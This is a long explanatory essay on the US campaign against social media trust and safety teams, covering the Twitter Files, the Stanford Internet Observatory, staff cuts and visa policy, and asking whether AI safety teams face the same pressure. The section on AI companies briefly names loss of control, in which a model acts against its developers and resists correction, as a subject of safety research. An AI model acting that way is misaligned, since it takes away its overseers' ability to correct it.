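# The campaign against social media trust and safety teams as a precedent for AI safety teams

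## What trust and safety teams and AI safety teams do

Trust and safety teams write and enforce an online platform's rules against abuse, fraud and harmful content. Between 2022 and 2025, a political campaign in the United States targeted these teams and the academics who studied the same problems. Their opponents published internal company files, sent subpoenas, filed lawsuits and, after January 2025, issued federal orders. Companies and universities cut back or ended much of the work.

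An AI safety team at a company that builds AI models tests them for dangerous behaviour and ways people could misuse them, and tries to reduce both. By 2026 some critics were describing this work as the old censorship under a new name. David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's adviser on AI in 2025, attacked a plan to place outside safety evaluators inside AI companies. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (2026), a post on X from 18 September, he called the evaluators the new trust and safety layer. Three days later *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, likened the AI safety field to the early growth of what the group calls the censorship industry.

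Whether what happened to social media trust and safety teams will also happen to AI safety teams depends partly on how similar their jobs are. It doesn't depend only on that, because campaigners can succeed even when they misdescribe the work of the people they target.

### An ordinary week in trust and safety

*Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, separates trust and safety from computer security by whether a system is being used as designed. A hacker who gets private messages out of a company's database has made the system do something its engineers never intended, which is a security problem. A threat sent through the same company's messaging product is a trust and safety problem, because the product worked as intended. Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook, thinks this kind of abuse does far more harm to ordinary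 people than hacking does.

Much of trust and safety work is reviewing queues of content. In its *Terms of Service Report* (2026) to California's attorney general, TikTok says its safety staff review videos that software has flagged but cannot judge, posts that users have reported, and videos that are gaining views quickly. They also hear appeals and write new detection rules as abusers change their habits. To find known child abuse images, TikTok's software first checks for matches with lists of digital fingerprints that child-protection organisations compile.

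Other cases need an investigator. Stamos and colleagues describe a hypothetical one on an invented platform. During a routine quality check, a manager notices that a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts are posting videos of children dancing, with the same phrases and similar backgrounds. No single video breaks a rule. An investigator discovers that all the accounts come from one phone and gets permission to read the owner's private messages. In them, the owner discusses meetings with the children and, in one case, a price. A company lawyer files the report that federal law requires and contacts the FBI, which obtains a search warrant. The investigator shuts the accounts down and preserves the evidence. The team then rewrites the guidelines that had allowed the videos.

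According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, and 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East. In the last three months of that year, its platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. A smaller part of Meta's ordinary work involved politics. It broke up covert influence operations from Russia, Iran and China, including an Iranian network of fake political scientists who criticised Israel and American foreign policy.

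### How much of the work concerns political speech

Misinformation makes up a small part of trust and safety teams' work, measured by the number of decisions. BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results* reports that misinformation of all kinds accounted for 1.6% of the videos TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 21.2% for sensitive or mature themes. An approaching election seems to raise the share only a little. Calcalist reported that 3% of the videos TikTok removed in Israel before the October 2026 election fell under the platform's rules on integrity and authenticity, which cover both misinformation and election manipulation.

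The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to log their moderation decisions in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. It shows 3.7 billion decisions over six months. The most common label is a catch-all for breaches of a platform's terms, followed by labels for unsafe products and consumer information. But the database includes online shops, so this ranking is a poor guide to what social media platforms moderate.

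In *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, examined moderation decisions from a single day, 31 July 2024. Harm to "civic discourse or elections" accounted for a relatively small portion of the decisions that carried a specific label. By far the most common specific label was "illegal or harmful speech", which is awkward for defenders of the field because a good deal of political argument could fit under it.

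*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion moderation decisions by the eight largest social media platforms in the months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. It found no meaningful change, though one would expect a rise if policing political speech were a large part of the job. Of the eight most prominent spikes, the researchers could confidently tie only one to the elections. It came in September, when LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments as election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. The paper acknowledges that vague labels may have hidden other changes. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) confirms that the labels are vague. It cites an estimate that more than 99.8% of entries rest on a platform's own terms rather than on any law, and shows that the catch-all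 category overlaps with the specific ones. This evidence suggests that political speech is a small part of the work, but the labels are too vague to give an exact share.

Counts of moderation decisions also don't show which ones critics object to most. Several platforms suspended President Trump after his supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Each suspension counts as one decision, the same as removing a listing for a fake handbag. Trump and his officials still cite the suspensions as proof that technology companies target conservatives.

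Mistakes add to the suspicion, because someone whose political post is wrongly removed can't easily tell whether the cause was error or bias. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that eight or nine actions in every hundred were wrong. Meta had earlier reported its mistakes as a share of all content, saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% in a quarter. Users produce hundreds of billions of posts in that time, so a rate just under 0.1% could still mean more than a hundred million wrong removals.

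### How the field grew, and how politics came in

Stamos and colleagues trace trust and safety teams to the late 1990s. Sacks wrote that social media companies created them during the panics over Russian interference and Covid-19, in order to censor conservatives and dissidents, but his dates are wrong. *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, by the field's professional association, TSPA, describes early efforts against people who opened accounts in bulk to send spam. According to TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, Google's team grew largely out of efforts to stop people gaming its search rankings, and Facebook's early work dealt with things like pornography in users' feeds. By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies already had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work (Citron and Waldman, 2026, *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*).

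Sacks's account of the growth that came next is better supported. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit, had used hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 of advertising around the 2016 presidential election. Soon afterwards, the company promised senators who were asking about Russian interference that it would double its safety and security staff to 20,000, including contractors, by the end of 2018, The Independent reported. Mark Zuckerberg was again discussing election defence when he announced that Facebook had done so, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook beefs up its defense against election interference*. Meta's *Preventing Election Interference* later gave figures of around 40,000 people and more than $20 billion in spending since 2016.

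Those totals cover all safety and security work, not just elections. Yet the company kept citing them in answer to a question about elections, which may help explain why people came to see the whole field as a political project.

Elections and the pandemic also changed the judgements the teams had to make. No political party backs spammers, but a false rumour about ballots usually helps one side, so removing it looks partisan to that side and leaving it up looks partisan to the other. Covid-19 rules tied moderation to what health authorities believed at the time, and those beliefs changed. In February 2021 Facebook started removing claims that the virus was man-made, and in May it stopped. By then Democrats, as Stamos and colleagues put it, wanted platforms to take down more hate speech and disinformation, while Republicans wanted them to take down less.

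Jackson (2025) argues in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* that many of the field's most important achievements came from social pressure and the threat of regulation more than from regulation itself. If that is right, the teams depended on political conditions and had little protection when those conditions changed. Twitter's new owner made deep cuts to its trust and safety teams from late 2022. Citron and Waldman describe companies firing trust and safety staff and shifting the remaining work towards legal compliance, with paperwork replacing earlier collaboration on safety.

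### Two different jobs inside AI companies

The comparison with AI conflates two kinds of staff. An AI safety team studies what a model could do or help someone do. It looks for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for misuse by customers. It also studies loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and resists correction.

AI safety teams run uplift tests, among other tasks. Testers give the same exercise to two groups of people with little training in biology. The exercise is harmless but resembles a step in making a pathogen. One group can use the model, and the other has only a search engine. If the group with the model does much better, the team has reason to ask for stronger safeguards before release, or for a delay.

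An AI content policy team decides how a model should respond on sensitive and disputed subjects. For abortion, for example, the team writes guidance on whether the model should offer its own opinion. It then sends the model two matched requests, one for the best case for a ban and one for the best case against, and compares the replies. If the model writes an eager essay for one side and a hedged paragraph for the other, the team changes the guidance or the training.

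Choosing how a model answers questions about abortion raises the same difficulty as handling election rumours did, because every choice pleases one side. The pathogen test looks more like child-safety work, since people disagree about how large the danger is but neither party wants it. Sacks's argument is weakest here. He warns of censorship, but the plan under attack concerns evaluators, who test models for danger and don't script their views on abortion. Evaluators may soon have official work too. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

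Still, the two jobs overlap. A safety team that makes a model refuse questions about viruses also limits what a curious student can learn from it, and whoever sets that limit has some power over speech. AI companies also employ ordinary trust and safety staff. Alice Goguen Hunsberger, who has done trust and safety work at OpenAI and the dating app Grindr, was among those who objected when the State Department began treating such work as grounds for refusing visas.

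### What "censorship" means to each side

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from suppressing speech but does not bind private companies, so a platform may delete a post that the government could never ban. Most of what trust and safety teams remove in America is legal, apart from such things as child abuse images and credible threats. Stamos and colleagues point out that the Constitution also protects platforms, because the Supreme Court treated moderation in the *NetChoice* cases as a form of editorial judgement, like a newspaper's. A 1996 statute, Section 230, also broadly shields platforms from lawsuits over what they leave up or take down. AI developers are private companies too, so the First Amendment does not oblige them to let a model answer every question.

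Most defenders of trust and safety say that only a government can censor. Their opponents use the word more broadly, with some justification, because a few companies host much of the country's political debate, and a person banned by all of them loses most of the audience, whoever made the decision. Sacks accuses trust and safety staff of working with left-wing campaign groups to police public debate and do an "end-run around the First Amendment". Opponents also complain that officials can get a company to remove what the law forbids them to remove themselves. Lawyers call this kind of informal government pressure jawboning, and the Supreme Court heard a challenge to it in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

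Michigan Public's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the department told consular officers to search applicants' work histories for jobs in fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety. Anyone "complicit in" censoring protected expression in the United States would be ineligible for a visa. A lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute responded that the First Amendment protects such work. Raymond's *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers* (2026) reports that a federal judge, James Boasberg, blocked the policy in July 2026 as a likely violation of the First Amendment. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) accused the secretary of state himself of censorship.

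### The means of pressure

Six means of pressure recur in the cases:

- Publishing internal files. Someone with access releases staff emails and messages, and readers judge a team by its worst lines.
- Subpoenas. A congressional committee demands documents and testimony. Complying takes months and lawyers, even if the committee finds nothing.
- Lawsuits. In American courts a defendant who wins generally still pays its own costs. Twitter needed six years to defeat one suit over Islamic State accounts on its platform.
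- An owner's decision. Whoever controls the company dismisses the team or drops the programme.
- Loss of funding or contracts. A government or donor stops paying for research, or an agency stops buying from a company.
- Visas. Officials refuse entry to foreign staff and researchers, or threaten to remove those already in the country.

The First Amendment can protect the campaign's targets from officials who withhold a visa or a contract to punish speech, which is why Judge Boasberg could block the State Department's policy. It doesn't limit a private company's staffing decisions, so no judge could use it to make Twitter's new owner keep the moderators.

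## The Twitter Files

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. Five weeks later he began giving a few writers he chose access to the company's internal emails and chat messages, and they published what they found in long threads on Twitter. The series, which became known as the Twitter Files, ran from 2 December 2022 to March 2023. Many Republicans took it as proof that the federal government had run a censorship system through a private company. Most of what the documents show is less dramatic, though some of it reflects badly on Twitter.

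### Who saw the documents

Matt Taibbi, formerly of Rolling Stone, published the first thread on the evening of 2 December. Bari Weiss, a former New York Times columnist, received her invitation by text message that evening, according to her account, *Our Reporting at Twitter* (2022). She and her colleagues worked in a windowless room at Twitter's headquarters, according to an excerpt from her account on the conservative blog Power Line (2022). They went through lawyers and used document-search software to look for names and dates, Fox News reported. Weiss said that Musk set only one condition, that they publish first on Twitter. Michigan Public (2022) reported the same condition for the whole group. Taibbi told his readers that he had agreed to conditions but didn't list them.

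The access also went beyond old messages. *Twitter Files* (Dissent, 2022) quotes a report that Musk told his new head of trust and safety, Ella Irwin, to supply screenshots of the moderators' view of users' accounts.

These arrangements limit how much the threads can prove. Musk chose the writers, and nobody outside could read the quoted messages in context. Taibbi warned that third parties had run the searches, so he might have seen only some of the material. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, asked Musk to publish everything, but Musk never did. The messages seem genuine, since former executives later answered questions about them under oath and none called them fake.

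### The Hunter Biden laptop story

On 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published emails about the foreign business dealings of Joe Biden's son Hunter, taken from a laptop he had left at a repair shop in Delaware. Twitter stopped users from sharing links to the story, even in private messages. It also locked the accounts of the Post and of the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, who had tweeted about the story. Twitter cited a 2018 rule against distributing hacked material.

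Some staff found that reason weak. Yoel Roth, who worked on election threats and later ran the trust and safety department, wrote at 8:51 that morning that the story "isn't clearly violative" of the rule. By 10:12 he was citing a consensus of experts that it looked like a hack followed by a leak. When a congressman later asked who the experts were, Roth answered that his team had been following what cybersecurity specialists were tweeting, according to the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I* (2023).

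The team was thinking of Russian military intelligence, which had hacked and leaked Democrats' emails in 2016. Congress had blamed the platforms for doing too little about it. Roth told the committee in his *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD* (2023) that he had recommended a milder step, stopping Twitter's algorithms from promoting the story while the company learned more. The rule didn't include that option, so his superiors applied it strictly and blocked the links. Under questioning, Roth added that he hadn't disagreed with them enough to object.

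Musk wrote that Twitter had acted under government orders. Taibbi, working from documents Musk had given him, reported that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the decision. *What's actually in the Twitter Files?* (2023), a summary of the first fourteen instalments by the podcast Capitalisn't, quotes him on this.

Michael Shellenberger, another of the chosen writers, made the subtler case that FBI warnings had primed Roth to misread the story. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019, so it could have known that the material was real, yet all through 2020 its agents warned platforms to expect a Russian hack-and-leak operation. The argument has some merit, since Roth himself says that fear of repeating 2016 led to the mistake. But he also testified that no official had told him the story was fake or hacked. Hunter Biden's name had come up as a possible target at one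 meeting between companies and law enforcement, and Roth believed that another company had raised it. Shellenberger also pointed to ten documents that an FBI agent, Elvis Chan, sent Roth on the evening before the story ran. Roth recalled that they had nothing to do with Hunter Biden, and testified that Chan and the FBI had said the same.

### Hidden limits on reach, and Trump's ban

Weiss's thread of 8 December described what Twitter called visibility filtering. Staff could tag an account to keep its posts out of the trending list or search results without telling the owner. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor of medicine who had argued that Covid lockdowns would harm children, was on a "Trends Blacklist". The radio host Dan Bongino had at one point been on a "Search Blacklist", and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk's account was tagged "Do Not Amplify".

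In 2018, two Twitter executives wrote, "We do not shadow ban." The company defended that statement with a narrow definition, under which a shadow ban hides posts from everyone except their author. The tags did less than that, so the statement was technically true. But Twitter did keep secret blacklists, and most people who read the statement would have concluded that it kept none.

Weiss's evidence for political bias is much weaker. She named several famous conservatives but didn't report how many accounts carried such tags or what their owners' politics were, so readers couldn't compare conservatives with other users. Capitalisn't notes that an internal Twitter study had found its algorithms favoured the political right, although that is little evidence about tags that staff applied by hand. One tag even protected a conservative account, Libs of TikTok, from ordinary moderators. Twitter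 suspended the account six times in 2022 for hateful conduct, but staff had instructions to take no action against it without consulting a group of senior executives.

Three threads covered Trump's removal from Twitter on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol. That morning he tweeted praise for his voters and then announced that he would not attend Biden's inauguration. The staff who assessed the tweets concluded that he had broken no rule. More than 300 employees had signed a letter demanding a ban, and later that day Twitter imposed one, citing how people were receiving and interpreting his words. In 2019 the company had said it did not try to determine every possible interpretation of a leader's tweets. It had also left up a tweet in which Iran's supreme leader called Israel a cancerous tumour to be eradicated. One junior employee warned colleagues that such "one-off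 ad hoc decisions" were a slippery slope.

Twitter's executives improvised rules, but they had also done so in Trump's favour. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former member of the safety policy team, told the committee about a July 2019 tweet in which Trump suggested that several Democratic congresswomen go back to the places they came from. Twitter's guidance gave almost exactly that phrase as an example of abuse against immigrants. Her team recommended marking the tweet as a violation, but Del Harvey, the vice-president in charge of trust and safety, overruled them. A day or two later the example was gone from the guidance. Navaroli also testified that her team drafted a policy against coded incitement to violence before the Capitol attack, but managers refused to approve it.

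### What the agencies asked for

In *From the Twitter Files* (2022), Taibbi called Twitter an FBI subsidiary and described a "master-canine relationship" between the two. He counted more than 150 emails between the FBI and Roth from January 2020 to November 2022, or about one a week. Before the 2020 election, Roth also met weekly with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

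Some of the emails were New Year greetings or reminders about calls. Others listed accounts that the FBI thought might break Twitter's own rules. Many of these accounts had few followers, and some were plainly joking, like a self-described ballot counter who threatened not to count the votes of people without masks. Roth told the committee that he didn't think this was a valuable use of the FBI's time, though he saw no First Amendment problem with it.

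Twitter often refused government requests. It did not act against every account on the FBI's lists, and Roth resisted the bureau's attempts to get user data without the normal legal process. When agents asked for evidence of foreign influence, the company repeatedly replied that it had found nothing worth reporting. It also tried to keep a State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda from dealing with Roth directly.

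David Zweig's instalment on Covid-19 described pressure on Twitter from the Trump and Biden administrations. Early in the pandemic, Trump's officials wanted help countering rumours of runs on grocery stores. Biden's officials later wanted action against vaccine sceptics, especially the writer Alex Berenson, and were "very angry" that Twitter had not removed more of them. Zweig found that executives did not fully give in, and that staff often debated cases with more care for free speech than the government showed. He also found that Twitter suppressed legitimate argument. It put a "misleading" label on one user's tweet that displayed official data from the Centers for Disease Control.

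In one instalment the government clearly got what it wanted, which was for posts to stay up. Lee Fang reported that in 2017 the US military's Central Command sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts that it used to spread its messages, and asked Twitter to give some of them special treatment. The same day, Twitter exempted accounts on the list from its spam and abuse checks. Twitter later learned that the military was running accounts under false identities, but left many of them up for two years or more while publicly boasting about how fast it removed other countries' propaganda.

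### The charge of government censorship

James Comer, the Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, said the federal government had used Twitter to do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself. His colleague Jim Jordan gave the best argument for this at the hearing. When an FBI agent reports a lawful post for breaking Twitter's terms of service, the government may get it removed without having to justify the removal in court. Twitter would also find it hard to treat an FBI email like a complaint from a stranger, particularly when, as Taibbi showed, the bureau's offices wrote back to ask whether the company had acted.

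Defenders of Twitter reply that both parties made requests. Trump was president when the 2020 meetings took place. Navaroli recalled her supervisors saying that in 2019 his White House wanted a tweet taken down because the model Chrissy Teigen had insulted him in it. In May 2020 Trump tweeted that Republicans would strongly regulate social media platforms or close them down before letting them silence conservatives, which is closer to an open threat than anything in the FBI's emails. Taibbi wrote that he saw no Republican requests in the company's election channel, though people had told him they existed. All this counts against the idea of a Democratic scheme, but it doesn't weaken Jordan's argument, which is just as strong whichever party holds the White House.

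Some of the threads also left out facts or got them wrong. Taibbi showed a message listing tweets for review "from the Biden team", and a reply saying that staff had handled them. He didn't mention that at least four of the five contained nude images of Hunter Biden, which Twitter's rules and California law prohibited, or that Joe Biden was then a candidate who held no government office. In his first thread, *The Twitter Files* (2022), he cited several sources who said Twitter normally needed an official finding of a hack before applying its hacked-materials rule. Roth denied this under oath. Shellenberger wrote that Chan had arranged top-secret clearances for Twitter executives, but Roth testified that they never followed through on the plan.

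The nineteenth instalment accused Stanford-linked researchers of demanding the censorship of true statements about vaccines. In *Virality Project* (2026), Renée DiResta published the full text of the email behind that accusation and said that Taibbi had cropped it. She is defending her own project, but readers can now check the email themselves.

Lawyers for Musk's own company disputed his claims about the files in court. Trump and others had sued Twitter over their bans, a judge had dismissed the case, and in May 2023 the plaintiffs tried to revive it with material from the files. Twitter's lawyers answered that none of the messages showed an official ordering the company to take a post down or threatening to punish it for refusing, CNN (2023) reported. They also addressed the roughly $3.4 million that the FBI had paid Twitter since October 2019, which Musk had presented as proof that the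 government paid the company to censor. The money reimbursed Twitter for answering legal requests for user data, as a federal statute allows.

Twitter's lawyers were arguing for their client, and keeping the case closed would have saved the company money. But they were also contradicting claims that Musk, the company's owner, had himself promoted. They denied only coercion, and Jordan's complaint was broader than that. It may be improper for an official to send a platform lists of jokes about voting even if the official makes no threat. The courts took up that harder question in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

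### What Twitter's former leaders conceded

The strongest criticisms concern Twitter's own judgement. Dorsey called blocking the laptop story a mistake, and Roth told Congress the same. Blake Montgomery, a journalist who discussed the first thread on WNYC Studios' *What We Learned From Elon Musk's Twitter Files*, thought the documents were newsworthy and the mistake was enormous. Twitter had said at the time that it couldn't verify the Post's story, but Montgomery pointed out that verifying news stories had never been its job.

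Twitter changed its policy within 24 hours, but the Post stayed locked out for two weeks, mostly under a rule the company had already admitted was wrong. Gadde (2023), who was Twitter's chief legal officer, says in *Written Statement of Vijaya Gadde* that the company did not apply new policies to old cases, so it told the newspaper to delete its original tweets and post them again. The Post refused. Gadde now says that Twitter should have restored the account immediately.

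Roth said that the employees who answered emails from campaigns and members of Congress had no say over enforcement, and that Twitter had deliberately separated the two groups. But he acknowledged that nobody outside the company could have known this, and that without openness people would reasonably assume there was room for abuse. The staff's political leanings made that assumption easier. One thread reported that 99% of their political donations in 2022 went to Democrats. Roth even called one of Comer's bills an important step forward. It would restrict how government employees press social media companies over content.

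### Yoel Roth and the February 2023 hearing

Roth left Twitter on 10 November 2022, three weeks before the first thread. The day before he left, Musk was sharing Roth's posts about the team's work against hateful conduct, according to Shacknews' *Twitter Head of Trust and Safety Yoel Roth quits the company* (2022).

The threads made Roth nationally known. While they were coming out, Musk shared a false allegation that Roth condoned paedophilia. Roth testified that this led directly to a wave of homophobic and antisemitic threats, and that Twitter removed very little of it. The Daily Mail published where he lived, and he had to leave his home and sell it. He told the committee that much more junior employees had suffered as badly or worse. Strangers had published personal details of staff as far away as Manila and threatened their families.

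The committee held its hearing on 8 February 2023. Roth, Gadde and Navaroli testified alongside James Baker, a former FBI general counsel who had become one of Twitter's senior lawyers. Musk had dismissed Baker in December after learning that he had reviewed some of the documents before the writers got them. All four witnesses appeared under subpoenas that Comer said they had requested.

Comer read out an old tweet in which Roth had mentioned "actual Nazis in the White House", and Roth said he regretted the language. Nancy Mace, a Republican, described doctors whose posts Twitter had restricted and asked Gadde where she had gone to medical school. Roth couldn't answer some questions about his own messages because Twitter hadn't let him see them. In its press release, *The Cover Up* (2023), the committee said members had detailed how Twitter worked with the government to censor Americans,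 although the witnesses had denied under oath that any official ordered Twitter to block the laptop story.

No one can measure how many people such treatment drives out of a profession, but there are signs that it keeps them quiet. Workers at the field's annual conference in 2025 gave Platformer several reasons for not speaking in public, including that the threats they received for doing their jobs made them fear for their safety (*Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, 2025).

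### The job cuts

Twitter's mass layoffs came before the files could have discredited its trust and safety team. On 4 November 2022, four weeks before the first thread, the company dismissed about half of its 7,500 staff, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* (2022). Financial pressure explains much of this decision. Musk had borrowed almost $13 billion to buy the company, which meant interest of around $1.5 billion a year, and he said that it was losing $4 million a day (Fortune, 2023).

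Twitter's layoffs at first cut trust and safety less than the rest of the company. *Twitter exec says 50% employees lost jobs following acquisition* (Dang, 2022) reported Roth saying that 15% of his department had lost their jobs, compared with 50% of all employees. In a tweet quoted in Engadget's *Twitter's Head of Safety says election integrity is 'top priority'*, he said front-line moderators had lost the fewest jobs. By the end of the month he had resigned and was saying that Twitter no longer had enough people for safety work, according to Reuters' *Twitter not safer under Elon Musk* (2022). Taibbi's first thread came three days later.

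More cuts followed in January 2023, when an executive told reporters that Twitter had removed roles in areas without enough "volume" to justify them. The best overall figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, which used its legal powers to make the company, by then called X, answer questions about the period up to May 2023. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives these reductions since Musk's purchase:

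| Staff | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Trust and safety, worldwide | 30% |
| Trust and safety, Asia-Pacific | 45% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 52% |
| Public policy, worldwide | 78% |

X also told the regulator that it had no full-time staff working only on hateful conduct. Its typical response time had risen by 20% for user reports about tweets and by 75% for reports about private messages. It had restored 6,103 banned accounts, which the regulator understands to be only the Australian ones, and had given none of them extra scrutiny.

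If the 15% and 30% figures count the same staff, about half of the reduction in trust and safety came after the first layoffs. X gave no monthly breakdown, so some of the later losses may have come after the Twitter Files, but that timing wouldn't show that the files caused them. Musk commissioned the threads and ordered the cuts, and as the company's owner he didn't need the threads to justify the cuts.

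Jackson's *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (2025) describes how other technology firms also announced huge layoffs as the stock market fell from its high after the pandemic, and how these layoffs shrank their safety teams. Executives had begun to see those teams as a cost. Platformer names Meta, Google and Microsoft among the companies with repeated rounds of layoffs. Neither source gives the number of safety jobs cut, so it is hard to say whether these teams were cut more than others.

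Jackson and Platformer both think politics mattered as well as money, and Platformer puts much of the blame on conservative pressure. Musk also set an example for other executives. According to Platformer, he inspired Mark Zuckerberg to make smaller, more cautious cuts at Meta. After Musk cut Twitter's safety teams and made the site friendlier to far-right content, users and advertisers left and revenue fell, but by mid-2025 Jackson saw some evidence that advertisers were coming back.

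## Subpoenas, lawsuits and the winding down of the Stanford Internet Observatory

Musk could cut Twitter's safety staff because he owned the company. The campaigners had no such control over their opponents at Stanford University, so they used subpoenas and lawsuits. Alex Stamos founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in June 2019 to study how people abuse online services, and its subjects ranged from foreign propaganda to child sexual abuse material. The attacks concentrated on two projects it ran with other organisations. The Election Integrity Partnership tracked rumours about voting in 2020, and the Virality Project tracked rumours about Covid-19 vaccines. By June 2024 the observatory had lost its leaders and stopped studying elections, and the main lawsuit against it failed two years later.

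### How the Election Integrity Partnership worked

The idea for the Election Integrity Partnership came from four students whom the observatory had funded as volunteer interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect election systems. According to the partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), the students wanted to solve the problem that local election officials had nowhere to send false claims about voting for assessment, because no federal agency had a mandate to monitor and correct them. The observatory presented its plan to CISA on 9 July 2020. It launched the partnership later that month, 100 days before the election, with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

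The partners limited themselves to claims about the voting itself, such as wrong instructions, threats against voters, or unfounded assertions that someone had rigged the result. They left out claims about the candidates. Stanford says this is why the partnership did nothing about the Hunter Biden laptop story.

About 120 analysts, many of them students, worked in four-hour shifts. They recorded each rumour as a "ticket", a case file in the task-tracking program Jira. Analysts opened 79% of the tickets themselves. Most of the rest came from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that collected reports from state and local election officials.

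One ticket began on 13 October 2020, when a civil society group reported a Facebook post that advised voters about marks on ballots. The post was well meant, but the advice didn't apply everywhere, and people were copying it word for word. A junior analyst archived it, answered a standard list of questions and found the same text on other platforms. A senior analyst then tagged Facebook and Twitter, which let their staff open the ticket and check the post against their own rules. A manager added the Center for Internet Security so that election officials would hear about the rumour. A junior analyst watched the ticket until both companies had replied, then closed it.

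The published example doesn't include the two companies' decisions, but platforms usually took no visible action. The partnership handled 639 tickets between September and November 2020 and shared 363 of them with an outside organisation, most often Twitter. In December, the researchers used a program to check the 4,832 web addresses listed in the tickets. Platforms had labelled 21% and put a click-through warning on 1%. Another 13% were no longer available, and the remaining 65% showed no sign of action.

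These figures could be too high or too low, because some users may have deleted their own posts and the program couldn't detect when a platform had quietly reduced a post's reach. The partnership also didn't necessarily cause every label. Facebook labelled one post hours before the partnership reported it, according to Renée DiResta, the observatory's research manager (DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*).

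The partnership's own figures cast doubt on DiResta's further claim that the posts platforms removed were almost entirely threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. Platforms were most likely to remove these, but they also removed about half of the posts that made unfounded claims about rejected ballots. TikTok removed 64% of everything the partnership reported to it.

Conservatives had some reason to feel singled out, because the final report named 21 Twitter accounts that had repeatedly helped spread false or misleading claims, and all 21 were on the political right. They included Trump, two of his sons and The Gateway Pundit, a website whose founder later sued. The researchers found that right-leaning accounts had spread far more of these rumours. Users retweeted those accounts 17.8 million times in connection with the rumours, compared with 1.9 million times for left-leaning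 accounts, many of which were correcting the claims. The researchers acknowledged that their method of finding rumours might also have affected the list.

### The Virality Project

The Virality Project did similar work on Covid-19 vaccines for a few months around their introduction. It tracked conspiracy theories and claims about the vaccines' safety, effectiveness and distribution, and published weekly briefings so that health officials could respond. It also used Jira tickets and shared some with platforms, though DiResta says there were few. In the fact sheet *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, Stanford says that the project asked platforms which categories of rumour interested them, but denies that it ever asked them to remove posts about vaccine side effects.

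The Virality Project was harder to defend in principle than the election work. Anyone can look up the date of an election, but Stanford acknowledges that the project followed some vaccine rumours before anyone could tell whether they were true. A researcher who reports such a rumour to a platform may help suppress a claim that later turns out to be right. The risk is smaller if the report goes only to a health official, who can respond to the rumour without being able to delete it.

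### The claim of 22 million censored tweets

The accusation of censorship predated the Twitter Files. In October 2022 Robby Starbuck, a Republican who had tried to run for Congress in Tennessee, posted on Instagram that two federal departments had worked with the partnership to censor Joe Biden's opponents. According to PolitiFact, he also said that the partnership had put him on an "enemies list". The final report had named 21 accounts, including his.

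DiResta traces the figure of 22 million tweets to Mike Benz, a former State Department official who runs the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that later turned its attention to AI safety. Taibbi then brought the figure to a much larger audience, writing that the partnership had "succeeded in getting nearly 22 million tweets labeled" before the 2020 vote. Masnick (2023) quotes the University of Washington's rebuttal in *Matt Taibbi Can’t Comprehend That There Are Reasons To Study Propaganda Information*.

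The number comes from the partnership's final report, but it is a measure of how far the main rumours had spread on Twitter. The researchers calculated it after their live work had ended. They picked 153 rumours, then used links from the tickets and keyword searches to find tweets connected with each one in their existing collection of 859 million tweets from August to December that contained election-related terms. The total was 21,897,364, including retweets and tweets by people correcting the rumours. The largest group, 7.2 million tweets, concerned the claim that Dominion's voting software had switched votes to Biden. That claim is about the vote count, so it can't belong to the run-up to the vote.

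| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Tweets collected with election-related terms | 859 million |
| Tweets connected with the 153 rumours | 21.9 million |
| Web addresses listed in tickets, all platforms | 4,832 |
| Tweets identified as possible breaches of Twitter's rules | 2,890 |

The last figure, from Stanford's fact sheet, is the one relevant to censorship. It is about one tweet for every 7,600 in Taibbi's total, and platforms took no visible action on most of what the partnership reported.

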